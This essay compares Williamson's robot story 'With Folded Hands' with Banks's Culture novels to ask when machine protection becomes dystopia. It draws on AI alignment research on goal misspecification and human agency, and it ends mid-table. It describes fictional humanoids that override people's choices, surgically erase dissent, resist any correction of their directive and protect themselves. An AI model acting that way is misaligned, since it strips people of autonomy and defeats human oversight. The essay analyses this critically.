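# Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and Iain M. Banks's Culture: when does protection by machines become a dystopia?

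## What happens in the story, and what the Culture is

"With Folded Hands" is a 1947 novelette by the American science-fiction writer Jack Williamson (1908–2006). Small black robots come to a town with orders to serve people and guard them from harm, and follow them so thoroughly that the people are left with nothing to do and no way to object. The Culture is a fictional interstellar society in which the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) set nine novels and a few shorter pieces, published between 1987 and 2012. Its people also live under machines far more capable than they are, and depend on those machines for nearly everything.

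The machines in both settings want people to be safe and happy, and neither kind is greedy or trying to get rid of anyone. Yet readers usually consider Williamson's town a dystopia, while many of Banks's readers would like to live in the Culture. The obvious explanation is that the machines hold different values, and that Banks's machines care about freedom. A more sceptical one is that Williamson and Banks chose to show different things. Some people think the contrast is exaggerated, either because humans have no real power in either place or because they themselves would gladly accept Williamson's robots. Judging these views requires the details of both fictional worlds, and Williamson's is less familiar.

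Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War, with the atomic bomb on his mind, and much later he recognised his own overprotected infancy in it. John W. Campbell's magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published it in the July 1947 issue, with the warning "to protect—was to destroy" in its tag line. NBC broadcast a half-hour radio version on 15 April 1950 as the second of fifty episodes of *Dimension X*, according to Tangent Online's page on the series. In 1973 the story was included in the second volume of *The Science Fiction Hall of Fame*, an anthology based on a poll of the Science Fiction Writers of America, according to SFADB, a database of the field's awards and anthologies. Williamson also wrote a novel about the same robots, *The Humanoids* (1949), which ends differently.

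The story's most recent honour came in 2018, when the Libertarian Futurist Society, which rewards fiction about freedom, gave it the Prometheus Hall of Fame award. In the society's appreciation, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, William H. Stoddard points out that Williamson did not go back to the old tale of the monster that turns on its maker. Williamson instead took the helpful robot, which Isaac Asimov had already made familiar to readers of *Astounding*, and looked at it from another side.

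### The takeover of Two Rivers

Underhill, the central character, sells "androids", huge household robots that smash the crockery and need every order repeated slowly, at the right pitch. There are more of them on the market than people will buy. He owes money to the bank in his town, Two Rivers, and cannot see how to pay for his next consignment. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming building that was not there the week before. The sign on its window advertises the Humanoid Institute and its motto, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm."

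The motto is also the robots' built-in order, which they call the Prime Directive. (The *Star Trek* rule of the same name came two decades later and is unrelated.) The robots, called humanoids, are beautiful, smaller and slimmer than a man, with steel-coloured eyes that seem blind. One of them greets Underhill by name. He takes this for a salesman's trick, but the humanoids run the shop themselves, and they know his name because they have read the business cards inside his case. The humanoid that greeted him offers him a free trial at home and explains that humanoids have already eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. Then it politely tells him that it is time to discuss liquidating his business.

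The next morning a humanoid is waiting at Underhill's desk. It is a different unit, but it knows him too, because one central brain on a distant planet called Wing IV controls every unit. It has brought a form that would assign all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill replies that he prefers to run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid answers that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, and that people no longer need to care for themselves now that there are humanoids to do it. He orders it out, and it advises him to consult his attorney before it leaves.

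Underhill's business then fails in an ordinary way, but very quickly. One of his salesmen telephones to quit because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer returns the android she bought a week ago. She admits that it does everything the guarantee promised, but she has since seen a humanoid. The cashier at the bank, impressed by the Humanoid Institute's large new deposit, refuses Underhill a new loan and demands the old ones as they fall due. Humanoids deliver the new consignment of androids because the trucking company has already signed itself over. Underhill spends the last of his cash on toys and novelties, but the humanoids are giving toys away.

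When he goes back to the bank, humanoids are staffing the windows and desks. One tells him that the bank is petitioning for his bankruptcy and that a voluntary assignment would make things easier. He still refuses to sign. Every judge and attorney in town has a humanoid assistant by now, so the case takes only a few days. Then a gang of humanoids arrives with eviction orders, and one of them uses a bulldozer to push in the walls of his agency. To his surprise, the court lets him keep his house and car.

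Nobody breaks the law in this sequence. Underhill owes the money, his customers prefer the better machine, and the humanoids go through the courts. The humanoids don't need to threaten him, because almost everyone else in town has agreed to the exchange. Refusing comes to matter a great deal to Underhill, who sees agreeing as a final bow to a new god, but it delays the humanoids by only about a week.

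In the essay *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) reads the episode as a political allegory and compares it with Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", in which great computers plan the economy of the whole Earth. Those computers make small, deliberate errors that cost their human opponents money and influence, and Asimov presents the result as good. In Williamson's version a single productive apparatus absorbs every private firm, and Stoddard sees this as the old socialist programme of expropriating the owners, as a writer with individualist sympathies would fear it. The end state fits that description, but the route to it fits much less well, because Two Rivers has no party and no decree, only a firm with bottomless resources that drives its competitors' prices to zero while the creditors enforce their contracts. The story could therefore support a case against monopolies as well as it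 supports one against planning.

The humanoids take over public order in the same obliging way. Driving home in a rage after his interview at the bank, Underhill runs a red light and a humanoid "aiding the police department, temporarily" overtakes him. It does not fine him, since humanoids exist to serve people and not to punish them. It asks him to drive carefully during what it calls the present emergency, the short period before the service is complete. After that, every car will have a humanoid driver, and the town will not need a police force because humanoids will supervise every human being in it.

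When Underhill gets home, one of the machines opens the kitchen door for him and reaches for his hat. His wife Aurora has accepted a free trial, which only she can end, and she is delighted with it. In a single day the machine has cleaned the house, given their daughter Gay a music lesson, dressed Aurora's hair and started cooking the most elaborate dinner Underhill has ever eaten. Years of money trouble have strained the marriage, but tonight Aurora looks lovelier to him than at any time since the wedding. He asks her to send the machine away, she begins to cry, and he gives in. Williamson plays the scene partly as comedy, but Aurora really does get rest and pleasure that her husband's business never gave her.

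Then the humanoid begins to rebuild the house. One morning Underhill discovers that the machines have raised his roof while he slept and added a second storey underneath. The new doors slide open by relays that only a humanoid can work, so he has to call one whenever he wants to use the bathroom. When he asks for doorknobs, the humanoid tells him that human beings have no need to open doors. It also prefers that he not shave himself.

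The humanoids' service then becomes a set of prohibitions. Aurora may not cook, as Stoddard recounts, because a kitchen has sharp tools and hot surfaces. She may not drive in the country, because human drivers have accidents, or read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. On Wing IV, their home planet, the humanoids also ruled out most active sports and all laboratory science. They rationed alcohol, disapproved of tobacco, forbade other drugs and supervised sex. Suicide contradicts the Prime Directive, so they kept every means of it out of reach.

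People also give up things that no rule forbids. Scholarship was allowed on Wing IV, but people dropped it because a humanoid could answer any question they might study. They could still sing or play chess, but they knew the nearest machine did it better. The same thing happens in Underhill's family. Gay, who is eleven, had planned to become a great musician, but she gives up her music because she will never play as well as the humanoids. Underhill wanted as a boy to build atomic power plants, and he trained as an engineer before he went into his father-in-law's failing agency. A basement workshop and a liking for small repairs are all that remain of that ambition. He whistles as he mends the kitchen screen door on the evening before the humanoids first call at his office, his only wholly contented moment in the story. After a humanoid moves in and does every repair perfectly, he has nothing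 left to mend.

Any comparison with Banks should separate these two kinds of loss. Humanoids with milder rules could give Aurora her kitchen back, but they would still play the violin better than Gay. People in the Culture are in Gay's position all their lives, and their machines outclass them by a far wider margin.

### Sledge and the attack on Wing IV

On the day the shop opens, Aurora takes in a lodger named Sledge, a gaunt, shabby old man she saw collapse in the street. He cannot pay. He has a bad heart but refuses to go to hospital, and says he must finish some important scientific work in secret. Underhill privately awards Aurora's lodgers a point for each impossible statement, and Sledge earns many. He says he comes from Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and works on "rhodomagnetics", a force that acts instantly at any distance and is related to rhodium, ruthenium and palladium as magnetism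 is to iron. When Underhill mentions the humanoids at dinner, Sledge turns blue and gropes for his medicine.

All of it turns out to be true. After the bulldozer has demolished his agency, Underhill climbs the outside stairs to the flat over the garage, which still has its cracked plaster and worn carpet. Sledge can keep the humanoids out because he made them and wrote an exception for himself into their orders.

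He tells his history in a passage that Barnes & Noble reproduces from the Tor edition of the story. Sixty years earlier he was a young instructor in atomic theory on Wing IV. The woman he hoped to marry died in an accident at a biological weapons laboratory. He later published a few pages of seemingly harmless mathematics on the forces inside the atom, and several governments used it to develop a weapon. A beam of a few watts could split the heavy atoms in a distant enemy's electrical instruments, the silver coins in his pocket or the fillings in his teeth. The war lasted less than a year and killed most of the life on the planet.

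Sledge came out of his shelter feeling guilty and with no faith in human beings. He began building machines that would obey certain implanted commands forever, so that nobody could use them for war or crime. Politicians and adventurers wanted machines without such limits, so he fled to an island where the war had left no one alive and finished the work there alone. He made the humanoids first, and then the Central, the brain that directs them all. The humanoids rebuilt Wing IV and set off for other planets. Sledge stayed beside the Central for years and was happy, believing he had ended war, poverty and crime.

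Sledge changed his mind about the humanoids after a stranger tried to kill him. The man had crossed raw mountains and burning lava on foot to reach Sledge's office. He screamed that he would set men free, then fired and missed, and the humanoids rushed him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, he was in bed with a pale, silly grin. He knew his own name and recognized Sledge, but he did not remember the attack or his reasons for it. He kept whispering that he was fond of the humanoids, whose whole purpose was human happiness. The humanoids told Sledge that this treatment was common, and that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Prime Directive.

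Sledge toured the planet in his yacht to find out why anyone should hate him, and found people sitting with idle hands in splendid houses because "there was nothing left for men to do". He has seen a planet burn, and he calls this worse than war and worse than death. He is the only witness to life on Wing IV, and he is bitter, but Underhill's own experience gives his account some support. By the time he hears it, Underhill has already asked for his doorknobs and been refused. Sledge went back to the Central and tried to amend the Prime Directive so that people could take risks and live with the consequences. But he had built the brain to resist tampering, and the humanoids put him off the planet.

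He has been running for nearly fifty years. Three times he tried to return with weapons. On the last attempt the humanoids captured the men with him and removed their "dangerous purposes" along with their unhappy memories. He has also published his physics on one planet after another, hoping that people would make themselves strong enough to resist. The humanoids always arrived too soon, because they consider people who understand rhodomagnetics to be the most in need of protection.

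Sledge's last hope is the apparatus on the kitchen table. Unlike his old weapon, which split heavy atoms, it fuses light ones, as stars do. From the garage flat, he means to send a beam across 109 light-years and turn the seas of Wing IV into a brief nova. He expects no human deaths there, because the humanoids let nobody within three light-years of the Central. Every humanoid on every planet draws its power and its thoughts from that one brain, so all of them should stop the instant he sends the beam. He is counting on them having no defence against a new kind of weapon, because they apply everything they know with perfect efficiency but do not invent. Underhill, who knows some engineering but does not want to be a martyr, asks whether the weapon will also kill the two of them, and agrees to help when he hears that it will not.

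They finish the device and aim it at Wing IV, but it fails to stop the humanoids. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery despite his immunity.

When Underhill sees him again, Sledge is in hospital, cheerful and with no memory of his former life. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, a plot summary, the humanoids blame a brain tumour. They say that Sledge's belief that he had created them and had to destroy them was a symptom, which they have cured. Sledge agrees that he is happy in their care. He is now like the man who once came to shoot him, and just as grateful. Underhill is the only person left in Two Rivers who knows where the humanoids came from, and he has just seen that they removed this knowledge from Sledge.

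A humanoid drives Underhill home. When it notices that something is troubling him, he quickly assures it that nothing is wrong. He says he has discovered that he is perfectly happy under the Prime Directive and doesn't need an operation. Then he sits in the car with his hands folded on his knees because he has nothing left to do.

Williamson prepares the image from the first evening, when Underhill meets his wife's lodger, Sledge, and is struck by his hands, which are enormous, scarred and plainly used to work. Sledge stares at them as he describes the idle people of Wing IV. The story ends with the hands of Underhill, who had liked to mend things.

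### The Culture

Banks's Culture does without money because machines make whatever people ask for and nobody has to work for a living. Its citizens belong to various humanlike species, and most of them live on enormous ships or on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds millions of kilometres across. They have redesigned their bodies so that they hardly ever fall ill, can change sex by wishing it, and can release a range of drugs into their blood at will. They commonly live for three or four centuries, and most then choose to die.

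Superintelligent machines called Minds run all this. Each Mind runs a ship or a whole Orbital, and can talk to all its inhabitants at once while managing the climate, transport and defences. Minds have personalities and friendships, and they like to give their ships joking names. Drones are smaller, less powerful machines with roughly human intelligence or better, and they are citizens just as humans are.

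The Culture has no head of state, no standing parliament and almost no formal law. Residents vote on some questions, many of them local. The Minds arrange the rest and handle most dealings with other civilisations, including the secret ones. People fill their time with love affairs, parties, games, art, travel and sports that can kill them. They know that a Mind could play a game or compose a symphony better than they can, but they carry on anyway. Anyone who dislikes this arrangement may leave the Culture.

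### Custodians, paternalism and autonomy

The humanoids and the Minds differ in almost every outward respect, but both are *custodians*, meaning machines with the power to govern people's lives and the aim of doing them good. A machine can be a custodian whether or not it succeeds, and however it got its power. Underhill's androids were not custodians, because they had no intentions towards people, good or bad, and could barely do a household task like laying a table.

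*Paternalism* is overriding or restricting a person's choice for that person's own good. A woman who hides her husband's cigarettes, when he wants to smoke and has said so, is acting paternalistically. If she only asks him not to smoke beside the baby, she is not, because she is protecting somebody else. The humanoids act for both reasons, sometimes in one conversation. When the one on traffic duty tells Underhill to respect the stop lights, it is protecting other people's lives, and any human policeman would have told him the same. But they lock Aurora out of the kitchen only because she might burn her own hand.

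*Autonomy* is running one's life by one's own reasons and choices. A patient with a bad knee exercises it by listening to the surgeon, thinking it over and deciding to live with the limp, even if the decision is unwise. Accepting help can also be an exercise of autonomy, as it was when Aurora took the free trial. She was tired, the offer was attractive, and she could still have sent the humanoid away. She lost much of her autonomy when she wanted her kitchen back and could not have it.

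Sledge in his hospital bed is harder to classify. He wants the humanoids' care and is getting it, so nobody is overriding any wish he now has. But he has that wish because the humanoids operated on him, and before the operation he had spent fifty years trying to get away from them.

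## How an order to protect people becomes total control

Sledge wrote the short order that led to his own operation. Almost anyone might have chosen the same words, and he tells Underhill that he never meant the humanoids to apply them so thoroughly. But the humanoids are not malfunctioning. Their control over people comes from following the order, which they cite as their reason for nearly everything they do.

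### The clauses of the Prime Directive

"To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm" gives three commands without ranking them. The humanoids' actions show how they rank them, and they obey readily when obedience puts nobody at risk. After the attack on Wing IV fails, Sledge collapses, and Underhill orders a humanoid to get the doctor. It stands still because Sledge's exemption forbids the machines to help him unless he asks. Underhill then tells it to call the doctor for him instead of for Sledge, and it agrees at once.

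The humanoids stop obeying people when safety is at stake. In the full text of the story, reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, Underhill goes down to the basement for his tools and learns that the humanoids have taken away his son's darts. He says sourly that he supposes they will supply wooden blocks instead. The humanoid answers that wooden blocks are dangerously hard and may splinter, and offers plastic ones. Then it tells him that his tools must go too. Later a humanoid tells Sledge that the order to respect his freedom "is subordinate to the Prime Directive".

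The word "happiness" does not occur in the Directive, but the humanoids use it constantly. In the *Astounding Science Fiction* text, one of them tells Underhill that they exist "only to increase the happiness and safety of mankind". This aim comes from Sledge, who says he built their central brain to ensure both. Unhappiness therefore counts as a harm, which changes how the humanoids respond to a complaint. Aurora is miserable without her kitchen, and they have to guard her from misery as well as from burns. They could give the kitchen back or change Aurora so that she no longer misses it, but only the second option keeps her away from the stove.

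The humanoids are also allowed to hurt people. The one that stops Underhill's car says that its kind "cannot injure any human being, unless to prevent greater injury to another". The last word seems to rule out hurting a man for his own good, yet the humanoids cut into healthy brains. They can get around the rule by calling the operation a cure, as they do when they invent Sledge's tumour, or by treating a rebel as a danger to everybody else. The Directive has no clause about self-preservation, but Stoddard points out that the humanoids protect themselves anyway, because they could not guard anyone if they ceased to exist. A man who attacks their central brain therefore threatens everyone on every planet they look after, and almost any injury to him is the lesser harm.

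The instruction to "serve" does harm even where there is no danger to protect people from. The humanoid refused to let Underhill have doorknobs, which were harmless, because its service "includes every task" and opening a door is a task. If obedience had come first, he could have ended this by telling the machine to stop.

Sledge built the brain to resist tampering, so nobody, including him, can correct the order. Late in the story, a humanoid tells Underhill that human beings "lack discrimination of good and evil", and that he has proved it by trying to break the Directive. By this reasoning, any objection to the humanoids is evidence that the objection should not count.

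Sledge's exemption shows that the humanoids could have behaved differently. For weeks they leave him alone with his cold dinners, cracked plaster and dangerous tools, though he is sick. They know about his weapon and let him finish it because they want the fusion process as a source of power. They interfere only when he tries to use it. They operate on him only after he gives up the exemption, while he is lying on the floor and believes he is dying. Sledge knew how to write the exemption everyone needed, but he wrote it only for himself and ranked it below the Directive.

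### Asimov's Three Laws

Readers of *Astounding* in 1947 already knew Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a set of rules for safe robots. Asimov stated them in his 1942 story "Runaround", as Stoddard notes. The New Atlantis essay *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* traces them to a meeting in December 1940 between Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor who later published Williamson's story. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt people or let them come to harm "through inaction". The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others.

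The words "through inaction" in the First Law matter most here. Because of them, a robot must not only avoid causing harm but also step in whenever it foresees harm, even when people knowingly take the risk. Telling the robot to go away does not help, because the First Law overrides its duty to obey.

Asimov had noticed the problem. In "Little Lost Robot", which *Astounding* published four months before Williamson's story, scientists' work exposes them to brief doses of radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The scientists' employers therefore order some robots without the inaction clause. But such a robot could drop a weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. In Asimov's earlier story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear.

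Stoddard argues that Asimov and Williamson started from nearly the same rules, but Asimov's robots help people while Williamson's humanoids control them. He attributes the difference to politics. Asimov's robots resemble government agencies as American liberals of the 1940s saw them, as obedient servants of the voters. Williamson's humanoids resemble the regulators that conservatives saw, who appealed to the public welfare to take away people's choices.

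This explains why each writer found his own version plausible, but the machines also differ. Most of Asimov's robots have separate brains and particular jobs, so a robot that works in a mine does not interfere in people's homes. The humanoids share one brain and can send a unit to every house, so they can act on any harm they notice. In "The Evitable Conflict", Asimov gives machines similar reach, and they start to behave more like humanoids, quietly damaging the careers of a few executives for the sake of humanity. The New Atlantis lists among the standard criticisms of the Three Laws that they might work too well, as robots move from protecting individuals to protecting the species.

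The same essay imagines a robot minding children when one of them asks for ice cream. To be sure of doing right, the robot would have to settle open questions in nutrition, child psychology and parenting. Then the child wants to climb a tree, which is risky, though taking risks may be vital to growing up. The essay concludes that more computing power will not answer such questions, because people disagree about how much each outcome matters. The humanoids treat the matter as settled, and take away Aurora's sweets because "the slightest degree of overweight reduces life-expectancy".

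### A worked example

What a machine does to protect someone depends heavily on how it weighs one thing against another. Suppose a woman likes to swim in a lake, and over a summer she has a 0.001 chance of an accident that would do her 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm of letting her swim is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit. If a machine forbids it, she is safe but suffers 3 units of distress. If the machine also gives her a treatment that removes her wish to swim, the distress goes away, and the only harm left is the inconvenience of the treatment, which is 0.1 units.

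| | Let her swim | Forbid it | Forbid it and treat her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected bodily harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress or inconvenience | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Total harm | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Total if losing the choice costs 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.1 |

A machine that minimises total harm lets her swim as long as it has no treatment, because the harm from swimming is 1 and the harm from forbidding it is 3. Once it has a treatment that removes her objection, it forbids swimming and treats her, because the total harm is then only 0.1. Neither the danger of the lake nor the machine's values have changed. Such a machine could behave well for years, giving its makers no warning, until a treatment became available.

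Now suppose the machine also counts a loss, *v*, whenever it takes a choice away. The total loss from forbidding and treating is then 0.1 + *v*, while the loss from letting her swim is still 1, so the machine lets her swim if *v* is more than 0.9. It must count *v* whether or not she minds, because the treatment would remove any frustration she felt.

Placing a value on choice does not protect every choice. If she takes up a sport with a 0.01 chance of the same accident, letting her play has an expected loss of 10. A machine that sets *v* at 2 would forbid the sport and treat her, because the expected loss would then be only 2.1.

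Giving bodily safety *absolute priority* means that nothing else can outweigh even a small loss of it. A machine with this ranking compares bodily harm first and considers other harms only to break ties. Swimming scores 1 for bodily harm and a ban scores 0, so the machine forbids swimming with or without a treatment. It would still do so if the chance of an accident were one in a billion or if *v* were a million.

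Another solution is to forbid the machine to stop an adult who understands a risk and is taking it only on herself, whatever the machine calculates about harms and benefits. It can warn a swimmer about the current and offer her a life jacket, but then it must let her swim, and it must let her take up the more dangerous sport too. She may drown when the machine could have saved her. Someone also has to decide whether she understands the risk, and the humanoids would say that nobody does. The rule therefore protects her only if the machine can't treat her wish to swim as proof that she is confused.

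The humanoids' plastic blocks make them look like machines that give bodily safety absolute priority, but some details don't fit. On Wing IV they rationed alcohol when they could have banned it. They also make people happy through brain surgery, which carries some bodily risk even when done skilfully. They are more like a machine that minimises total harm and has an easy treatment for distress. If the machine can easily remove the distress a ban causes, it makes sense to ban wooden blocks to prevent splinters. The humanoids' absolute ranking puts freedom below both safety and happiness.

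### Would a cleverer machine see the mistake?

Some readers will feel that machines as capable as the humanoids ought to notice that something has gone wrong. Richard Loosemore argued for this view in his 2014 paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He was attacking a thought experiment, then common in writing about AI risk, in which a machine ordered to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward.

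Loosemore considered such stories logically incoherent. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its makers can make mistakes, and that its instructions only roughly summarize what they wanted. If everyone on Earth objected to the drip, the machine would have excellent evidence of an error. Loosemore did not see how it could carry on despite such a glaring contradiction and still count as superintelligent. He thought the machine would more likely detect the fault in its own design.

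His critics replied that understanding what people meant is different from being motivated by it. A machine may know that its makers regret their instructions, but this won't change what it does unless something in its design makes their regret count. Similarly, a salesman may know exactly what a customer needs and sell him something else. Williamson's story fits the reply, since the humanoids understand what Sledge wants to do to the Central well enough to stop him before he reaches the relays.

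Loosemore also suggested that designers could make a machine consult people before it did anything forceful. This is a sensible precaution, but a machine that can make people approve of what it has done must ask them first. Sledge would have refused the operation if the humanoids had asked him beforehand, but afterwards he tells Underhill that they are "pretty wonderful", whoever designed them.

In 2014 both sides were arguing about machines that nobody knew how to build. Language models have since supported Loosemore's position on what machines would understand. They learn from human writing, and a current model can easily explain why drugging people into contentment is not kind. It does not interpret "make people happy" as literally as the thought experiment seemed to require.

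*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used language models to grade how well 25 AI assistants supported people's capacity to shape their own futures, using 3,000 simulated requests. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for faults on a written list. In one test, a statistics student wanted help seeing why a number kept falling but did not want to be told the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave the answer anyway and scored 0. The company's later Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked guiding questions, suggested an experiment and scored 10.

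The results on conduct fit the view of Loosemore's critics better. The assistants generally gave only low to moderate support, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that neither greater capability nor training to follow instructions consistently improved it. In the test closest to Williamson's theme, a user must choose between a very unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, and something conventional like money. The test measures whether the assistant helps the user act on the unusual priority or steers them towards the conventional one. Anthropic's models did best on the benchmark overall but worst on this test.

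The benchmark shows that models can recognise respect for a person's choices more reliably than they practise it. That doesn't make them equivalent to Williamson's humanoids. An assistant that answers too quickly may have a bad habit, which is very different from having a rival goal.

### Machines that only do what people want

The humanoids follow a standing order against the wishes of the people they serve. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that machines with no such order, built only to help people do what they intend, could also leave people with very little control. A machine that tries to satisfy our intentions also influences them through what it recommends and what it makes easy. Because simple wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, a machine that aims at our approval may end up simplifying our wishes, even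 without instructions to do so or any ill will toward us.

They illustrate this with a mouse on a small grid. Some squares hold food, one is dangerous, one offers company and one is unknown. A superintelligent machine trying to help the mouse removes the danger, but it removes other squares too, until the mouse has little more than it needs to survive. Something similar starts in Two Rivers before the humanoids operate on anyone. Their sales booklet shows a young woman stooping over a stove, then relaxing in a negligee while a machine kneels to serve her. A humanoid predicts that the free trial will make most people glad to sign.

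Mitelut and colleagues also simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options that gave equal rewards in the long run. Random outside influences changed how valuable each option seemed over time, but the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that knew the person's values and recommended whichever option it rated highest. Each recommendation also raised that option's value slightly, by one two-hundredth of the size of the random influences. In time the person settled on a single option and collected more reward from it than before.

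The nudge is tiny, but it always pushes the same way. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel out, typically leaving a value about 100 (the square root of 10,000) from where it started. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in one direction add up to 50. The favoured option does not have to be better than the others. In a separate run, an AI that only watched the person's choices rated one of four equally good options best 31 per cent of the time and another 18 per cent.

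The simulation is weaker evidence about real people, because the person in it never gets bored, resents advice or notices that the other three options are gone. When Mitelut and colleagues limited how far the AI could shift any value, the options survived, a result they call trivial.

Later work has tested only parts of the argument. Sturgeon and colleagues cite it among their reasons for building a benchmark, but their users are simulated and each exchange is a single request and reply, which leaves no time for anyone's wishes to change. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports relatively low scores for current models on protecting users' agency and thinking. A model could complete a task and still do reasoning that the user ought to have done. No model passed the test on intruding into a user's planning, though the paper cautions that its grading may be partly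 to blame.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes following people over time to see whether an AI agent leaves them more or less able to manage without it. Warning signs would include fewer attempts to do things alone and distress when the agent is unavailable. The paper gives no results for this plan, and the claim that people's wishes narrow over months of use still needs a study of this kind.

As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues want machines to protect agency as a separate goal. They measure a person's agency by adding up the values of all the goals still open to her. A plain sum would let a machine close off one goal as long as it raised the value of another by more. Suppose the lake and concerts are each worth 5 to the swimmer. A machine that closes the lake and raises the value of concerts to 12 has increased her total from 10 to 12. So when a goal's value shrinks, they multiply it by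 a penalty factor, and they want to allow for a penalty so severe that no economic gain could make up for it. Such a penalty would give agency the absolute priority that the humanoids give to their Directive.

The formula does not quite do this, because the factor applies to whatever is left of the goal. If the lake is closed completely, nothing is left to multiply, so the total stays at 12 however large the factor is. It would be better to penalise the amount lost. At 2 points for each point lost, closing the lake subtracts 10 points, and the total falls to 2.

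Even a better formula would leave open the question of who applies it. Mitelut and colleagues think that people are bad at noticing when they lose control, so machines must increasingly judge this for them. A machine would then have to protect a person's control too, and may have to protect it against that person's own wishes. Aurora accepted the free trial because she was tired, and as a result she lost the kitchen, the car and her sewing needles. A machine that put her future options above her present wishes might have refused to take over the housework, leaving her to keep scrubbing floors when she wanted help.

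## The view that the Minds differ because they value freedom

The Culture is pleasant and Two Rivers is not, and the most obvious explanation is that the Minds value freedom in the ordinary sense. A machine that valued Aurora's freedom in this way would have scrubbed her floors for as long as she liked and given the kitchen back when she asked for it. The humanoids want people to be safe, and happy in a sense that surgery can produce. The Minds also want people to be safe and happy, but they want them to be free, to differ from one another and to pursue their own projects as well, and they accept some injuries and deaths as a result.

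Critics often describe the Culture as valuing freedom. It "values personal freedom above all else", according to Publishers Weekly's review of Banks's novel *Look to Windward*. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes its philosophy as liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible". Sledge similarly concluded that his own machines lacked a regard for freedom. The change he tried to make at the Central would have let people "risk their lives if they pleased", as people on Banks's Orbitals do.

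If the view is right, the machines' manners don't determine whether their protection becomes a dystopia. A Mind that took over Two Rivers might be sarcastic to Underhill, but Aurora could still cook and drive, and Sledge would keep his memory. If the humanoids' Central took over an Orbital, the people there would lose their dangerous sports even if it learned to tell jokes. The view explains less about Gay, whose trouble didn't come from a prohibition.

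### What Banks wrote about the Culture

Banks explained how he thought the Culture worked in a long essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture*, which his friend Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup in August 1994. Banks (1994) began by reminding readers that the Culture does not exist. Norman's doctoral thesis on the ten books of the series, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, describes the Culture as Banks's vision of his "personal utopia", so we should expect him to be generous to it. The essay is still his plainest statement of what he meant the Minds to want.

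The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations, or find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. Theft is rare because nobody is short of anything. The worst crime is murder, which Banks defined as irretrievable brain death or, for a machine, total loss of personality. The Culture offers the murderer treatment and assigns him a "slap-drone", a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

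Most people in the Culture live for about three centuries with the bodies of twenty-five-year-olds, then age and die, and they think of death as giving shape to life. Some choose biological immortality. Others have their personalities copied into machines, or go into storage and wake once a century to see if anything interesting has happened. Banks wrote in this passage that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", but he can't have meant it literally, since a murderer has to accept a slap-drone.

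Banks admitted some wish-fulfilment in giving people glands that release drugs on command and letting them change sex at will, but he also gave both abilities a serious purpose. If most people chose to spend their lives drugged, the Culture would know that something was badly wrong with reality and would, he hoped, try to improve it. If one sex had a better life than the other, people would gradually switch to it until the pressure for equality became too strong to ignore. The humanoids correct anyone they find miserable, whereas in Banks's scheme misery is information about the society, available only if people are free to act on how they feel.

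So far the essay supports the freedom view, but it is much less helpful on what the Minds want. For almost all of the Culture's history, machines have designed the next machines, and Banks listed what they build in: a desire to live, to have experiences and to understand things, and some enjoyment of existence and of their own thinking. The list does not mention humans or their freedom. Banks thought that intelligent machines might well agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that their designers might be able to encourage this. He was more definite that they would value variety. A machine could fill the universe with copies of itself, he wrote, but "where is the fun in that?" He thought a uniform universe, with nothing left to discover, would appal any self-respecting AI.

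Banks gave the Minds a direct motive for liking variety but not for respecting freedom. They may respect it out of good manners, or because free people are more varied and so more interesting.

He did foresee something like Gay's problem. People hate to feel useless, he wrote, and those in the Culture would find "a slightly empty existence" in enjoyment alone. His remedy was Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, whose good works let everyone at home feel indirectly useful. *Look to Windward* has a more personal answer. Ziller, an alien composer who lives on the Orbital Masaq', asks the Mind that runs it whether it could write a symphony like one of his. The Mind could, and it compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain and finds that other people have flown to the top for a picnic. Ziller goes on composing. The Mind's respect for freedom explains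 why it would never stop him, but not why he still wants to write music while Gay no longer wants to play it.

### Seven matched cases

Banks's essay leaves the Minds' motives uncertain, so how they behave when people want to do something dangerous, sad or strange is better evidence. The evidence on the humanoids comes from the 1947 story, reprinted in Silverberg's anthology *Men and Machines*, though some of it is only Sledge's recollection of Wing IV. For the Minds, it comes from the essay and two Culture novels, *Excession* (1996) and *Look to Windward* (2000).

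| Case | What the humanoids do | What the Minds do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadly sport | Forbid most active sports; discard Aurora's archery set | Let people raft down a river of lava | Sledge's account and the workshop scene; *Look to Windward* |
| Refusing a backup of one's mind | **Silent:** the story has no backups | Let people refuse, and let them take part in deadly sports anyway | *Look to Windward* |
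| Choosing to die | Keep every means of suicide out of reach | Allow it | Sledge's account and the new bathroom; Banks's essay |
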